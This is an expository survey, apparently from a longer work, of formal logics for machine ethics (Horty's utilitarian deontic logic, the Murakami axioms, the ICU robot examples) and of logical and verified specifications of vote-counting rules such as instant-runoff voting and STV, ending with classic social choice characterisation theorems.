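An older analysis gives a different answer. It holds that whatever is true on the best histories ought to be the case, and that an agent is obligated to act as she does on those histories. The woman gambles in the best history, h₁, so on this analysis she ought to gamble. Horty considers his own analysis superior, and the example is a good reason to agree with him, since the woman can choose to gamble but cannot choose h₁.

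However, one choice rarely dominates another when outcomes are uncertain. The woman has no obligation whether refraining is worth 0.01 or 9.99. If she wins with probability p, gambling has an expected utility of 10p, so maximising expected utility would require her to gamble whenever p was above 0.5. Horty's rule leaves both choices open even if p is 0.99.

The same thing happens with the sleeping patient. Jeremy weights each outcome by its probability and wakes him. In Horty's logic, neither choice dominates, because waking him could have a utility as low as −0.2, if it annoys both him and his roommate, while waiting could have a utility of 0 or as low as −1. The robot therefore has no obligation to wake him or to wait. This result would be common, since almost anything a robot does could go badly and almost any omission could turn out fine. *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems*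 (Shea-Blymyer, 2021) surveys the strengths and weaknesses of this approach, under the name "Dominance Act Utilitarianism", as a logic for machines that have to obey norms.

### Several agents, and Murakami's axioms

When several agents act at once, Horty compares an agent's choices separately in each *state*, meaning each combination of choices by all the other agents. K ≤ K′ then requires that, in every state, each history in K′ is at least as good as each history in K. This makes dominance easier to achieve, because K′ in one state is no longer compared with K in another.

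Yuko Murakami's *Utilitarian Deontic Logic* (2004) gives axioms for a simplified form of this logic, in which a set of possible worlds replaces the histories through a moment. Each world has a number for its value, and each agent's choices divide up the worlds. Agents are independent, meaning that every combination of their choices occurs in some world.

The axioms govern statements that something is settled, that an agent sees to it, and that an agent ought to see to it. Murakami (2007) reports in *Utilitarian Deontic Logic and a Sequel* that the axioms are complete, so every sentence that is true in all such models can be derived from them. Unlike higher-order logic, this logic is also decidable, so a program can always determine whether a sentence is derivable.

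Murakami also covers the case of infinitely many options. Suppose an agent can pick any whole number n, and the result is worth n. No choice is optimal, because a larger number always dominates. The utilitarian permission axiom would therefore forbid every option. Roughly, Horty's general definition says instead that an agent ought to see to it that A if every choice from some point upwards in the ordering guarantees A. The agent then ought to pick a number greater than 2, but has no obligation to pick an even one.

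The logic also inherits Ross's paradox, a long-standing problem in deontic logic. If a robot ought to post a letter, then it also ought to post the letter or burn it, since every choice that guarantees the posting also guarantees "post or burn". Murakami concluded that in this respect Horty's operators are not essentially different from standard deontic logic. The extra obligation is harmless if the robot must meet all its obligations together, but it would be dangerous if a planner received "post or burn" on its own and chose the easier way to comply.

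### Two robots in an intensive care unit

Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello implemented Murakami's logic on a theorem prover in 2005. *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) describes how they used it and proposes that a robot should perform only actions it can prove permissible under an ethical code that people have chosen and formalised. If automated proof cannot settle a case, the robot stops and consults a human.

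In their example, two robots work overnight in an intensive care unit. Robot 1 looks after a patient on life support who is expected to recover and whose organs could save five other people. Robot 2 looks after a patient in extreme pain who needs a very expensive drug. Robot 1 can end life support and robot 2 can delay the drug to save the hospital money.

There are four candidate codes. Code J, which the paper describes as harshly utilitarian, obliges robot 1 to end life support. J* also obliges robot 2 to delay the drug. Code O, which is closer to common sense, obliges robot 2 not to delay the drug, and O* also obliges robot 1 not to end life support. The researchers also ranked the four possible outcomes. The best is that neither robot does harm, followed by only delaying the drug, then only ending life support, then doing both.

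Of the codes tested with the prover, only O* implies the best outcome. Under J and J*, at least one robot has an obligation to do harm. Code O fails because it does not constrain robot 1 at all.

The proofs also assume that a robot always does what it has a "stringent" obligation to do, where a stringent obligation is an obligation to see to it that one is obliged. In Murakami's simplified models, an obligation holds in all worlds or in none, so every obligation is stringent, and the assumption amounts to saying that the robots do whatever they ought to do. The result is therefore about the codes and does not guarantee that a physical robot will comply. Bringsjord and colleagues also acknowledge that their method does not yet cover what a robot should do after a human colleague has failed in a duty.

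These derivations start from obligations that the researchers stipulated for each code, not from utilities. The researchers marked the outcomes with symbols instead of numbers to avoid suggesting a utilitarian evaluation. But Horty's definition would have produced the obligations of O* from the ranking alone. If robot 2 gives the drug, keeping life support on leads to the best outcome and ending it leads to the third-best. If robot 2 delays the drug, keeping life support on leads to the second-best outcome and ending it leads to the worst. Keeping life support on therefore dominates, so robot 1 ought to do it. Robot 2 likewise ought to give the drug, because this improves the outcome whatever robot 1 does.

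Bringsjord and colleagues suggested that sceptical readers could check the proofs with an ordinary first-order theorem prover by encoding obligation and the logical connectives as functions. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, warn that encoding a whole proof system in first-order logic is accurate but can be inefficient. Their own prover temporarily replaces each statement about beliefs or obligations with a single symbol and calls a fast first-order prover. If the first-order prover finds no proof, their prover applies the rules for belief and obligation and tries again.

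They designed it for a richer logic, in which utility is only one of several conditions on an action. Under their version of the doctrine of double effect, the agent must believe that the action's net utility exceeds some positive threshold and that the action is not forbidden, and it must not intend any of the bad effects.

### Combining duty and utility

Another way to combine duty with utility is to rank the worlds by one and break ties by the other. In *A Model for Regulating of Ethical Preferences in Machine Ethics* (2018), Baniasadi, Parent and colleagues built a stit logic that does this and applied it to the same two robots. They gave ending life support a utility of 1 for robot 1, and withholding the drug a utility of 2 for robot 2. A world's group utility is the average of the two robots' utilities. The ranking by duty depends on how much harm the robots do.

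| Life support | Pain drug | Rank by duty | Group utility | Rank with duty first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept on | Given | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Kept on | Delayed | 2 (tied) | 1 | 2 |
| Ended | Given | 2 (tied) | 0.5 | 3 |
| Ended | Delayed | 4 | 1.5 | 4 |

Ranking the worlds by duty first leaves the middle two tied, and utility breaks the tie by placing the delayed drug above the ended life support. Baniasadi and colleagues conclude that robot 1 ought to keep life support on and robot 2 ought to give the drug. If utility comes first, there are no ties to break and the obligations are reversed.

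However, the obligation to give the drug does not follow from their printed definition of dominance, which leaves out Horty's states. That definition compares every world under one choice with every world under the other. Giving the drug can lead to the third-ranked world and delaying it can lead to the second-ranked one, so giving does not dominate. The obligation follows only if we hold robot 1's choice fixed, as Horty does.

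The researchers ran their examples on IDP, a system that combines first-order logic with inductive definitions and a solver. The user lists the worlds, the choices, both orderings and the formulas to evaluate. IDP then works out which formulas are true in which worlds, or answers a query about one of them. Like HERA, IDP evaluates one finite structure, whereas Arkoudas and colleagues' prover works from axioms.

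In another example, a robot looks after an elderly woman at home. A fire alarm sounds when her medicine is due, but there is no sign of fire. The robot can give her the medicine, call the fire brigade, or do something unrelated, and there are two worlds for each choice. Ranking the worlds by duty first puts both medicine worlds above both fire-brigade worlds, so the robot ought to give the medicine. When utility comes first, the paper's orderings put a fire-brigade world at the top, then a medicine world, then the other fire-brigade world, then the other medicine world. Neither choice dominates the other, so the robot ought to do one of the two but has no obligation to do either in particular.

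In the last example, an automated car is on a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus swerves into its lane. The utilitarian ordering ranks driving off the bridge first, and the ordering by duty ranks trying to squeeze past first. Neither ordering contains a tie, so the car's obligation depends only on which theory its programmer put first. Baniasadi and colleagues leave that decision to the user. Their method adds a useful tie-breaker to either theory, but it does not weigh one against the other, so with duty first, the smallest difference in duty overrides any difference in utility.

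### Utility as a test on an agent's reasons

*Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) uses logical notation differently, to state tests that an agent's reasons must pass. The tests apply to an "action plan", a rule by which an agent *a* takes the reasons C as justifying an action A. One test is that the agent can rationally believe the plan would still work if everyone with the same reasons followed it. A shoplifter's plan fails because shops would add security if everyone stole whenever they could get away with it. Another test is that the plan does not interfere with other people's ethical action plans without their informed consent.

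With the agent and the reasons C held fixed, the utilitarian test is

◇ₐ ∀B ( E(B) → u(A) ≥ u(B) ).

Here u is the total net expected utility of an action for everyone affected. E(B) means that the action B is available to the agent in the same circumstances and passes the other two tests. The diamond means "*a* can rationally believe that". The formula expresses the requirement from *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* that the agent can rationally believe no ethical alternative has greater expected utility. The formula is second-order because "for all B" ranges over actions, which Kim and colleagues treat as predicates.

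Kim and colleagues apply this test to a driver who wants to join a main road from a side street. Her reasons for pulling out without waiting for a gap are that she wants to enter the main road and that she can do so without waiting. In some parts of the world, other drivers expect this and make allowances. Elsewhere, it could cause an accident, so waiting has greater expected utility. The inequality is then false when waiting is the alternative, and the driver cannot rationally believe otherwise, so her plan fails the test and is unethical. In an autonomous car, the agent is the software's designer. Whether the test proposition is true depends on facts about local driving, which a company could collect by survey or machine learning.

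The gambling case shows how this test differs from dominance. If the woman knows that she has a 90 per cent chance of winning, gambling has an expected utility of 9, so refraining fails the test. If she has no information about the odds, she can presumably rationally believe that her chance is above one half or that it is below, so both gambling and refraining pass. Horty's rule permits both in either situation.

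In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim compare utilities only among ethical alternatives. They imagine a company that could raise its share price by giving false testimony that sends an innocent manager to prison. The testimony fails their autonomy test, so its utility is not considered. In a system that weighs duties by numbers, as the Andersons' later programs do, violating the manager's autonomy would have to count for −10,001 to outweigh a benefit of 1 to each of 10,000 shareholders, but only −2 if there were one shareholder. Hooker and Kim see no reason why the value of her autonomy should depend on how many people stand to gain.

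Hooker and Kim also discuss a machine that reminds a patient to take a medicine that would make her slightly more comfortable. If she refuses, the machine can notify a supervisor. The Andersons' system does not, out of respect for her autonomy. Hooker and Kim reply that her wish for secrecy is only a preference and that notifying interferes with no action plan of hers. They assume that notifying has the greater expected utility, so staying silent would fail the utilitarian test. If notifying would make her lose privileges that she planned to use, and she had not consented to this in advance, it would violate her autonomy. It would then be excluded from the comparison, and staying silent would pass the test. This is a narrow idea of autonomy, and many patients would object to being reported even if it interfered with none of their plans.

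Kim and colleagues state that they borrow logical notation without defining a deductive system or a formal semantics. Their formula is more precise than an English sentence, but it is not an axiom of a logical theory, so a program could not derive anything from it. They suggest that software could generate the test propositions automatically, but admit that this would be harder for the utilitarian test than for the others.

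### How utilitarian are these logics?

Horty's logic takes one value for each history and does not specify its source. A programmer could set it to the sum of individual utilities, as in the utilitarian rule, but the axioms do not require this. Murakami notes that the same axioms fit a version in which each agent has its own values. The same laws of obligation would therefore hold for a group of egoists who each ranked the worlds by personal gain.

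The axioms also do not depend on how much better one world is than another. Murakami's completeness proof shows that any consistent sentence of the language is true in some finite model whose worlds all have the value 0 or 1. For example, the gambling case uses the values 10, 5 and 0, but there is also no obligation if both gambling and refraining can simply turn out either good or bad. The language can express what an agent ought to do, but not that one outcome is twice as good as another.

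Baniasadi and colleagues combine individual utilities by averaging them, which ranks worlds the same way as summing when the group is fixed. But the individuals in their hospital example are the two robots, and the patients have no utilities of their own. Of the approaches described here, only the test by Hooker, Kim and Donaldson explicitly totals utility over everyone affected, and it has no proof system.

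In the care home example, suppose each of the three plans leads to a single history whose value is the sum of the residents' utilities. Plan a then dominates the other two, and the system ought to choose it. If a programmer enters the Borda points as the values instead, plan b dominates. Horty's "utilitarian" logic accepts either set of values because the nine residents' preferences are combined into one number for each plan before the logic is applied.

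## How is a ranked-choice rule written in logic?

Unlike Horty's logic, a theory of a ranked-choice rule includes the step that combines the residents' preferences. Its facts are the residents' rankings, written as sentences such as Prefers(5,c,b), which means that resident 5 ranks plan c above plan b. Its axioms define the winning plan in terms of those rankings.

### Majorities

The Condorcet winner has the shortest definition. Let M(x,y) mean that more people rank x above y than rank y above x. Then:

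- For all x, Condorcet(x) if and only if Available(x) and, for all y, if Available(y) and y ≠ x, then M(x,y).

In the care home, M(b,a) and M(b,c) both hold, so Condorcet(b) follows. A machine would need another axiom to choose an action when the majorities form a cycle.

The difficult part is M. For nine residents who never tie two plans, M(x,y) means that at least five of them rank x above y. First-order logic can express this by saying that there are five different people, i₁ to i₅, who each rank x above y. If a tenth resident moves in, a majority takes six people, so the formula has to be rewritten.

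No first-order formula about people and their rankings defines the majority relation M for groups of every size. Any proposed formula has a greatest depth, k, to which its quantifiers ("for all" and "there is") are nested. In one group, k + 1 people rank x above y and k people rank y above x. In a second group, the numbers are reversed, and everyone in both groups agrees about any other options. Evaluating the formula involves picking out at most k people at a time. We can match whoever we pick from one group with people who have the same rankings in the other, because each ranking is held by at least k people in each group. The formula is therefore true of both groups or false of both. But x has a majority over y only in the first group, so the formula does not define M. This is a standard result in the logic of finite structures.

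The remedies are the same as for the utilitarian sum. One is to number the people and keep a running total, which goes up by one at each person who ranks x above y. The proof above does not apply to such a theory, because it includes arithmetic and can tell the people apart by their numbers. Another is to use a language that can count, such as answer set programming:

votes(X,Y,N) ← plan(X), plan(Y), X ≠ Y, N = #count{ I : prefers(I,X,Y) }.

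beats(X,Y) ← votes(X,Y,N), votes(Y,X,K), N > K.

fails(X) ← plan(X), plan(Y), X ≠ Y, not beats(X,Y).

condorcet(X) ← plan(X), not fails(X).

The first line counts the individuals I who rank X above Y, and the second compares the two counts. A plan fails if there is another plan it does not beat.

### Points and rounds

The Borda count needs only one line for its totals, because an option gets a point each time somebody ranks it above another option:

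points(X,T) ← plan(X), T = #count{ I,Y : prefers(I,X,Y) }.

Plan b gets five points from its contest with a and six from its contest with c, for a total of 11. The two utilitarian axioms also define the Borda count, unchanged, if we set u(i,x) to the number of options that person i ranks below x. As logical theories, the utilitarian rule and the Borda count therefore differ only in where the values of u come from.

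Instant-runoff voting is harder because the later rounds depend on the earlier ones. Let R be the set of options still in the running, and let F(x,R) be the number of ballots that rank x above everything else in R. Ignoring ties for now, an option x in R wins from R if and only if

- F(x,R) is more than half the number of ballots, or
- no option in R has more than half, x does not have the smallest F, and x wins from the set that remains after we remove the option with the smallest F.

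The word "wins" appears on both sides of this definition, which is harmless because the set of options shrinks each time. With three options, we could write out both rounds in full, but a definition for any number of options needs recursion. It also has to refer to sets of options, not just single ones. The count is therefore easier to describe as a procedure than as a condition on the winner.

### Ballots that a proof uses up

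Most of the work on writing ranked-choice counts in logic comes from researchers who study elections, not machine ethics. They worried that computers were counting votes with programs that were hard to compare with the law. In *Linear Logical Voting Protocols* (2012), Henry DeYoung and Carsten Schürmann proposed writing the rules in linear logic, so that a single text could stay close to the legal wording and also run as a program.

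In classical logic, we can use a premise in a proof as often as we like, or not at all. In linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard introduced in 1987, a proof must use each ordinary premise exactly once. Schürmann (2012), in *Logical Frameworks*, explains the difference with a polling station where voters exchange an authorisation card for a blank ballot. If the axiom is the classical "if card, then ballot", we can derive that a voter with a card has a ballot and still has her card, which she could present again. The linear version, card ⊸ ballot, uses up the card. The symbol ⊗ joins two resources, and "!" marks a fact that a proof can use any number of times. For example, voters who must also show photo ID should get it back:

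card ⊗ !photo-ID ⊸ ballot.

Schürmann writes plurality voting as three rules of this kind. In them, count(N) means that N ballots are still uncounted, ballot(C) is a ballot for candidate C, and hopeful(C,M) means that C has M votes so far.

1. count(N) ⊗ ballot(C) ⊗ hopeful(C,M) ⊸ hopeful(C,M+1) ⊗ count(N−1)
2. count(0) ⊗ hopeful(C,M) ⊗ hopeful(D,K) ⊗ !(M < K) ⊸ hopeful(D,K) ⊗ count(0) ⊗ !defeated(C)
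3. count(0) ⊗ hopeful(C,M) ⊸ !elected(C)

Rule 1 uses up a ballot and the old tally and produces a new tally. A classical theory would keep the old tally, so the same option would have both three and four votes unless every fact carried a time. Rule 2 removes an option that has fewer votes than another. Rule 3 elects a hopeful option. It can complete a proof only when one option remains, because a finished proof must use every resource and a second hopeful option would be left over. With the nine residents' first choices, the proof uses rule 1 nine times, rule 2 twice and rule 3 once, and ends in elected(a).

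DeYoung and Schürmann also encoded the single transferable vote (STV), which extends instant-runoff voting to several seats. To win a seat, a candidate needs a quota of votes, usually the Droop quota. For V ballots and S seats, this is V/(S + 1), rounded down, plus 1. If a candidate has more votes than the quota, the surplus passes to the next choices on those ballots. If nobody has reached the quota, the candidate with the fewest votes is eliminated and those ballots pass to their next choices. With one seat, the quota is a majority (5 votes out of 9, for example), so STV is the same as instant-runoff voting.

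Schürmann remarks that first-order logic has trouble with the verbs in such a description, such as "transfer" a vote or "declare" someone elected. Linear logic turns each of them into an exchange of resources. In 2013, Beckert, Goré and Schürmann, in *Analysing Vote Counting Algorithms Via Logic*, printed one of the rules, which applies when a ballot brings candidate A up to the quota. In slightly simplified notation, it is

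tally(S+2, H+1, U+1) ⊗ uncounted(A,L) ⊗ hopeful(A,N) ⊗ !quota(Q) ⊗ !(Q ≤ N+1) ⊗ winners(W)
⊸ counted(A,L) ⊗ !elected(A) ⊗ winners(A,W) ⊗ tally(S+1, H, U).

The three numbers in "tally" are the open seats, the hopeful candidates and the uncounted ballots, and each goes down by one. L is the part of the ballot below A's name. The rule uses up the fact that A is hopeful, so A cannot receive more votes. The fact that A is elected is marked with a "!", so it stays available for the rest of the count. The rule also keeps a record of the counted ballot, because the program has to find a candidate's ballots again if that candidate later drops out.

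### A count as a proof

*Vote Counting as Mathematical Proof* (Pattinson, 2015) goes further and treats the counting rules themselves as rules of inference. A derivation starts from a table with every ballot uncounted, each step applies one counting rule, and the last line lists the winners. A reader can check the result by checking that each step applies its rule correctly. Pattinson argues that these rules are closer to the legal text than linear logic is, and that a reader needs less training to compare them with that text.

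His version of STV has eight rules:

| Rule | When it applies | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Start | At the beginning | All ballots are uncounted and all tallies are 0 |
| Count one | The top name on an uncounted ballot is a hopeful candidate below the quota | The ballot goes on that candidate's pile |
| Elect | A hopeful candidate has reached the quota and a seat is free | The candidate moves to the elected list |
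| Transfer | The top name on an uncounted ballot is no longer hopeful | That name comes off the ballot |
| Discard | An uncounted ballot has no names left | The ballot leaves the count |
| Eliminate | No ballots are uncounted and there are too many candidates for the seats | A candidate with the lowest tally drops out, and that pile becomes uncounted |
| Elected win | The elected candidates fill the seats | They are the winners |
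| Hopefuls win | The elected and hopeful candidates together do not exceed the seats | They are all winners |

Here is the count for the care home, with one seat and a quota of 5:

| Steps | Rule | Ballots left to count | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2–10 | Count one, nine times | 0 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 11 | Eliminate b | 2 | 4 | out | 3 |
| 12–13 | Transfer, twice | 2 | 4 | out | 3 |
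| 14–15 | Count one, twice | 0 | 4 | out | 5 |
| 16 | Elect c | 0 | 4 | out | 5 |
| 17 | Elected win | 0 | 4 | out | 5 |

At step 11, b's two ballots return to the uncounted pile. The transfer rule removes b from the top of each, so they count for c, which beats a five votes to four. The table is a proof that c wins, and a resident's daughter could check all 17 steps without seeing the program that produced them. At step 16, the rules would also have allowed a to be eliminated, since a has the lowest tally and the rules don't require c to be elected first. Plan c would still have won, as the only plan left.

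Pattinson wrote the rules in Coq, a program for building and checking mathematical proofs, and proved that every set of ballots leads to some list of winners if the quota is above zero. His proof shows how to find the winners, so Coq could turn it into a program that outputs the winners and a certificate listing the steps used to find them. A checker for the certificate needs at most six lines of code per rule, and Pattinson thinks a first-year student could write one. Several people who distrust one another could therefore each write their own. However, a valid certificate does not show that its ballots were the ones people cast, or that these eight rules were the ones they agreed to.

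The same rules can also support proofs about all possible elections. In *Formally Verified Invariants of Vote Counting Schemes*, Verity and Pattinson used Coq to prove that a candidate with more than half of the first preferences always wins a seat under this version of STV. The proof requires that the number of seats multiplied by the quota be at least half the number of ballots. Otherwise, a single-seat election could have a quota of 1, and the first choice on the first ballot counted would win. If other candidates filled every seat under this condition, their piles would hold at least half of the ballots. The majority candidate's supporters cast more than half, so the total would exceed the number of ballots cast. The Coq proof shows that the facts behind this argument are true at the start of the count and remain true after every step.

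### The CADE trustee election

The Conference on Automated Deduction (CADE) is a meeting for researchers who build theorem provers. Its bylaws set out a procedure called STV for electing trustees. Beckert and colleagues tested that procedure against a specification in first-order logic with arithmetic and arrays (numbered lists).

They did not try to define the correct winners completely, which they considered very hard for STV. Instead they wrote down conditions that any version of STV should meet. The main one is that each winner must have enough votes, and that no ballot may count towards two winners. In their formula, V is the number of ballots, Q is the quota, and a[i] = k means that ballot i supports the kth winner, with 0 for a ballot that supports nobody. The formula states that there is a list *a* such that every supporting ballot names its winner somewhere and each winner has exactly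 Q supporting ballots. The second part requires counting, so for each winner k there must also be a running total with

count[0] = 0,
count[i] = count[i−1] + 1 if a[i] = k, and count[i] = count[i−1] otherwise,
count[V] = Q.

The example has five ballots, two seats and a quota of 2. Three voters rank A first, B second and D third. One ranks D first and C second, and one ranks C first and D second. Under standard STV, A wins a seat and uses up two ballots, and the other seat goes to C or D, depending on how the count breaks a tie. The CADE procedure elects A and B, which standard STV cannot do because they would need four ballots between them and only three name either one.

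To look for such cases, Beckert and colleagues used a bounded model checker, which generates every possible set of ballots up to a chosen size, runs the count and tests the result. In linear logic, the count uses up the ballots, so none would be left for testing the winners. The checker avoids this with the connective &, which gives the same premises to two separate proofs. It found that the CADE count broke the condition on sets of ballots even smaller than the example. A search that finds no failures is only evidence that the count meets the condition, since a larger set might still fail.

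Unlike standard STV, the CADE count always sets the quota at more than half of the ballots, however many seats there are, and leaves seats empty if nobody else reaches it. It also starts again after each winner from the original ballots, with only that winner's name removed, so the ballots that elected the first trustee can also elect the second, and candidates who had dropped out return. A majority that votes in exactly the same way therefore wins every seat. In *On the Specification and Verification of Voting Schemes*, Beckert, Goré and Schürmann give the example of 100 seats and two parties with 51 and 49 per cent of the vote, whose supporters all follow the party list. Standard STV gives the parties 51 and 49 seats, while the CADE count gives the larger party all 100.

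Beckert and colleagues also tried to reconstruct how this happened. Around 1995, David Plaisted had complained that a contented minority could keep re-electing the existing trustees while everybody else split their votes. Beckert and colleagues believe that the board raised the quota in response. But with such a high quota, the first winner would have used up more than half of the ballots and nobody else could have won, so the board also had to allow ballots to be reused. Members had implemented the procedure more than once, tested it and debated it at length, but as far as Beckert and colleagues knew, nobody had noticed the result. They think the procedure is wrongly named, though they do not call it undemocratic. The case is a good argument for writing a rule's purpose separately from its steps, since each of the board's changes looks sensible alone.

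Most of this makes no difference when a machine picks one plan, because with a single seat and complete ballots the CADE count is ordinary instant-runoff voting, apart from ties. It chooses plan c for the care home. The specification's condition, however, permits all three plans, because every resident ranks them all and so at least five ballots name each plan. Beckert and colleagues' other condition forbids placing y above x when some chain of ballots supports ranking x above y and no chain supports the reverse. This condition excludes nothing in the care home either, because there are chains in both directions between every two plans.

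Beckert, Goré and colleagues later made these ideas more formal in *Verifying Voting Schemes* (2014). They define a ballot box as a multiset, a collection that ignores order but counts repetitions, so the four residents who submit identical ballots still have four votes.

### A library of verified counting programs

*Verification of E-Voting Algorithms in Dafny* (Büttner, Dießl and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source library of vote-counting programs with machine-checked proofs, available since December 2025. Dafny is a programming language in which the programmer states what must be true before a piece of code runs and what will be true afterwards. An automatic prover then checks that the code meets this specification for every permitted input. The library covers the Borda count, instant-runoff voting, STV and score voting. In score voting, each voter gives every candidate a number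 and the highest sum wins, which is the utilitarian rule with scores in place of utilities.

The researchers report that they proved all four programs correct against a definition of the rule. For instant-runoff voting, this is the recursive definition given earlier, in which an option wins if it has a majority now, or if it survives this round and wins the next. The proof guarantees that if the program returns an option, that option satisfies the definition, and if it returns 0, no option does. The rounds were the hardest part to get right. The team first tried to specify the winner directly, but succeeded only when they considered each option separately and asked whether it wins.

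The contract printed for STV is looser. It guarantees that the program fills every seat, and that anyone who wins by quota appears on at least one ballot and had reached the quota when elected. A program that eliminated the strongest candidate in each round instead of the weakest could meet these conditions. The parts of the program that transfer votes have their own contracts, but what "verified" means here depends on what the contracts require. Büttner and colleagues list proofs of more fairness properties as future work.

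The guarantees also hold only if every ballot names only real candidates and names none of them twice. The team runs the programs in an online voting service, which checks these conditions each time. If a check fails, the service deletes the election and emails all the voters, but a care robot with a patient waiting would need a better fallback.

### Ties

The definition "remove the option with the fewest first places" is incomplete because two options may tie for the fewest. If a tenth resident moves into the care home and ranks b over c over a, plan a will have four first places, short of the six needed for a majority, and b and c will have three each.

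| Treatment of the tie | Removed first | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all the lowest options at once (Büttner and colleagues' instant-runoff program) | b and c | a |
| Remove whichever comes first in the list (their STV program, with one seat) | b | c |
| Remove the one with fewer second places (the CADE bylaws) | c | b |
| Remove either (Pattinson's rules) | b or c | c or b |

Any of the three plans can win with the same ballots, depending on which plans are eliminated first. If only b is eliminated, its three ballots pass to c, which then beats a by six to four. If only c is eliminated, b beats a by the same score. If both are eliminated together, a is the only plan left and wins with all ten ballots, although six of the ten residents rank it last. Two programs in the same verified library would therefore give the care home different plans, and each would be correct by its own definition.

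Pattinson deliberately left ties open, so his rules allow one valid proof that b wins and another that c wins. Whatever Verity and Pattinson prove from these rules therefore holds for any program that follows them, however it chooses between tied candidates. The rules don't allow a program to remove both tied candidates at once, so the proofs don't cover a program that does. By contrast, Schürmann's three rules for plurality give no proof that anybody wins when two options tie for first place, because neither has fewer votes than the other and so one is always left over.

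A machine that has to act needs a theory that settles every tie. Beckert and colleagues require the same of real elections, because otherwise officials or their computers could influence the result. For STV, the theory must determine who drops out, who takes a seat first if several candidates reach the quota, and which of a winner's ballots count as surplus. A common way to handle the surplus is to pass on the same fraction of each of the winner's ballots. With only one seat, the theory only has to determine who drops out, since two candidates cannot both have a majority and the count ends when one does.

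If the machine breaks ties by drawing lots, the result of the draw has to go into the theory as a fact, or nobody can repeat the derivation. Breaking ties by list order avoids this, but the outcome then depends on how somebody typed the list. In the one-seat STV count for ten residents, c wins only because b comes before it in the alphabet.

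## Can a decision rule be specified by its properties alone?

Social choice theorists often list conditions that an acceptable rule should meet, instead of defining a rule directly, and then ask which rules meet them all. In logical terms, the conditions are the axioms of a theory and the rules that meet them are its models. In *What's in an axiom?*, Endriss and Schmidtlein (2025) distinguish two main kinds of result, namely characterisation results, which identify the only rule, or family of rules, that satisfies the conditions, and impossibility results, which show that no rule does.

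### Majority rule from three conditions

Suppose three residents vote between plans b and c. Each can rank the plans in two ways, which gives eight profiles. For each profile, a rule chooses b, chooses c or declares a tie, so there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible rules. In 1952, Kenneth May proposed three conditions:

- Anonymity: the result stays the same if voters exchange ballots.
- Neutrality: if every voter swaps the two options, the result swaps too.
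- Positive responsiveness: if an option wins or ties and a voter then moves it up, it becomes the sole winner.

Under anonymity, the result can depend only on how many residents prefer b. That number is 0, 1, 2 or 3, and each has three possible results, so 3⁴ = 81 rules remain. Neutrality determines the results for 0 and 1 from those for 3 and 2, which leaves nine rules. Suppose b could win or tie with one vote. By positive responsiveness, b would then win outright with two, and by neutrality so would c. But c has two votes exactly when b has one, so b would lose with one vote, which contradicts the assumption. Therefore b loses with one vote and, by neutrality, wins with two. Positive responsiveness then determines the results for the unanimous profiles, leaving only majority rule.

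May's theorem is that only majority rule satisfies these conditions, whatever the number of voters. Endriss and Schmidtlein suggest measuring an axiom's strength by the proportion of all possible rules that violate it. By that measure, anonymity and neutrality are equally strong in this example, since each excludes 6,480 of the 6,561 rules.

The theorem assumes only two options and a rule that uses only rankings. If plan c were unavailable, majority rule would choose b over a by five votes to four, although a has the larger sum of utilities. Anonymity is also a substantial ethical assumption. If the nine residents were voting on whether one of them should have an injection, most people would want her ballot to count for more than the others'. Endriss and Schmidtlein stress that nobody has to accept an axiom in every circumstance.

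### Three or more options

Plurality, the Borda count and instant-runoff voting all reduce to majority rule when there are two options, so May's conditions cannot tell them apart. With three options, instant-runoff voting no longer satisfies positive responsiveness. Suppose 17 people vote as follows:

- six rank A over B over C
- five rank C over A over B
- four rank B over C over A
- two rank B over A over C.

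The last two then change their minds and move A to the top.

| | A | B | C | Eliminated | Final round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 6 | 6 | 5 | C | A beats B, 11 to 6 |
| After the change | 8 | 4 | 5 | B | C beats A, 9 to 8 |

A wins the first count and loses the second, although the only change was that two people ranked A higher. Their support came at B's expense, and A needed to face B in the final round because A could beat B but not C. The example also violates weak monotonicity, which requires only that a winner who gains support should still win. Endriss gives an almost identical case for the two-round system that France uses to elect its president. Verifying a program against the definition of instant-runoff voting would not reveal the problem, because a correct program has to produce both results. Somebody would have to state monotonicity as a separate property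 and test for it.

Peyton Young's 1975 theorem characterises a whole family of rules, the scoring rules, as the only ones that satisfy four conditions. A scoring rule gives an option a fixed number of points for each position on a ballot and chooses the option with the highest total. With three options, plurality uses the scores 1, 0, 0 and the Borda count uses 2, 1, 0. Young's main condition, often called reinforcement, is that if two separate groups of voters choose some of the same options, the two groups voting together must choose exactly the options they share. The other conditions are anonymity, neutrality and continuity, which roughly means that when a small group joins a large enough one, the large group's choice prevails.

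Instant-runoff voting fails reinforcement, because two groups that each choose c can choose b when they vote together. In the care home, it chose plan c by five votes to four. Suppose seven more residents live upstairs, of whom four rank c over b over a and three rank b over c over a. Voting separately, they also choose c, by four to three. If all sixteen vote together, a has four first places, b has five and c has seven. The count eliminates a, all four of its ballots pass to b, and b wins by nine to seven.

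Young's theorem assumes that the same rule applies to groups of any size, and many different rules meet its conditions. The scores need not favour higher positions, so even a rule that elects the option with the most last places qualifies. In an earlier theorem, Young singled out the Borda count by adding two requirements to neutrality and reinforcement. A lone voter must get her first choice, and if every contest between two options is a tie, all the options must tie. Plurality fails the second requirement. If one ballot ranks a over b over c and another ranks c over b over a, every pair is tied, but b loses because it has no first places.

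No rule can satisfy reinforcement and always choose the Condorcet winner when there is one. The Borda count, for example, satisfies reinforcement. If three people rank a over b over c and two rank b over c over a, then a is the Condorcet winner because a majority ranks it first, but the Borda count chooses b by seven points to six.

### A weighted sum from preferences under risk

John Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 is the closest counterpart for the utilitarian rule. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. Harsanyi assumed that:

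- each individual's preferences between lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility
- the group's preferences satisfy them too
- if every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

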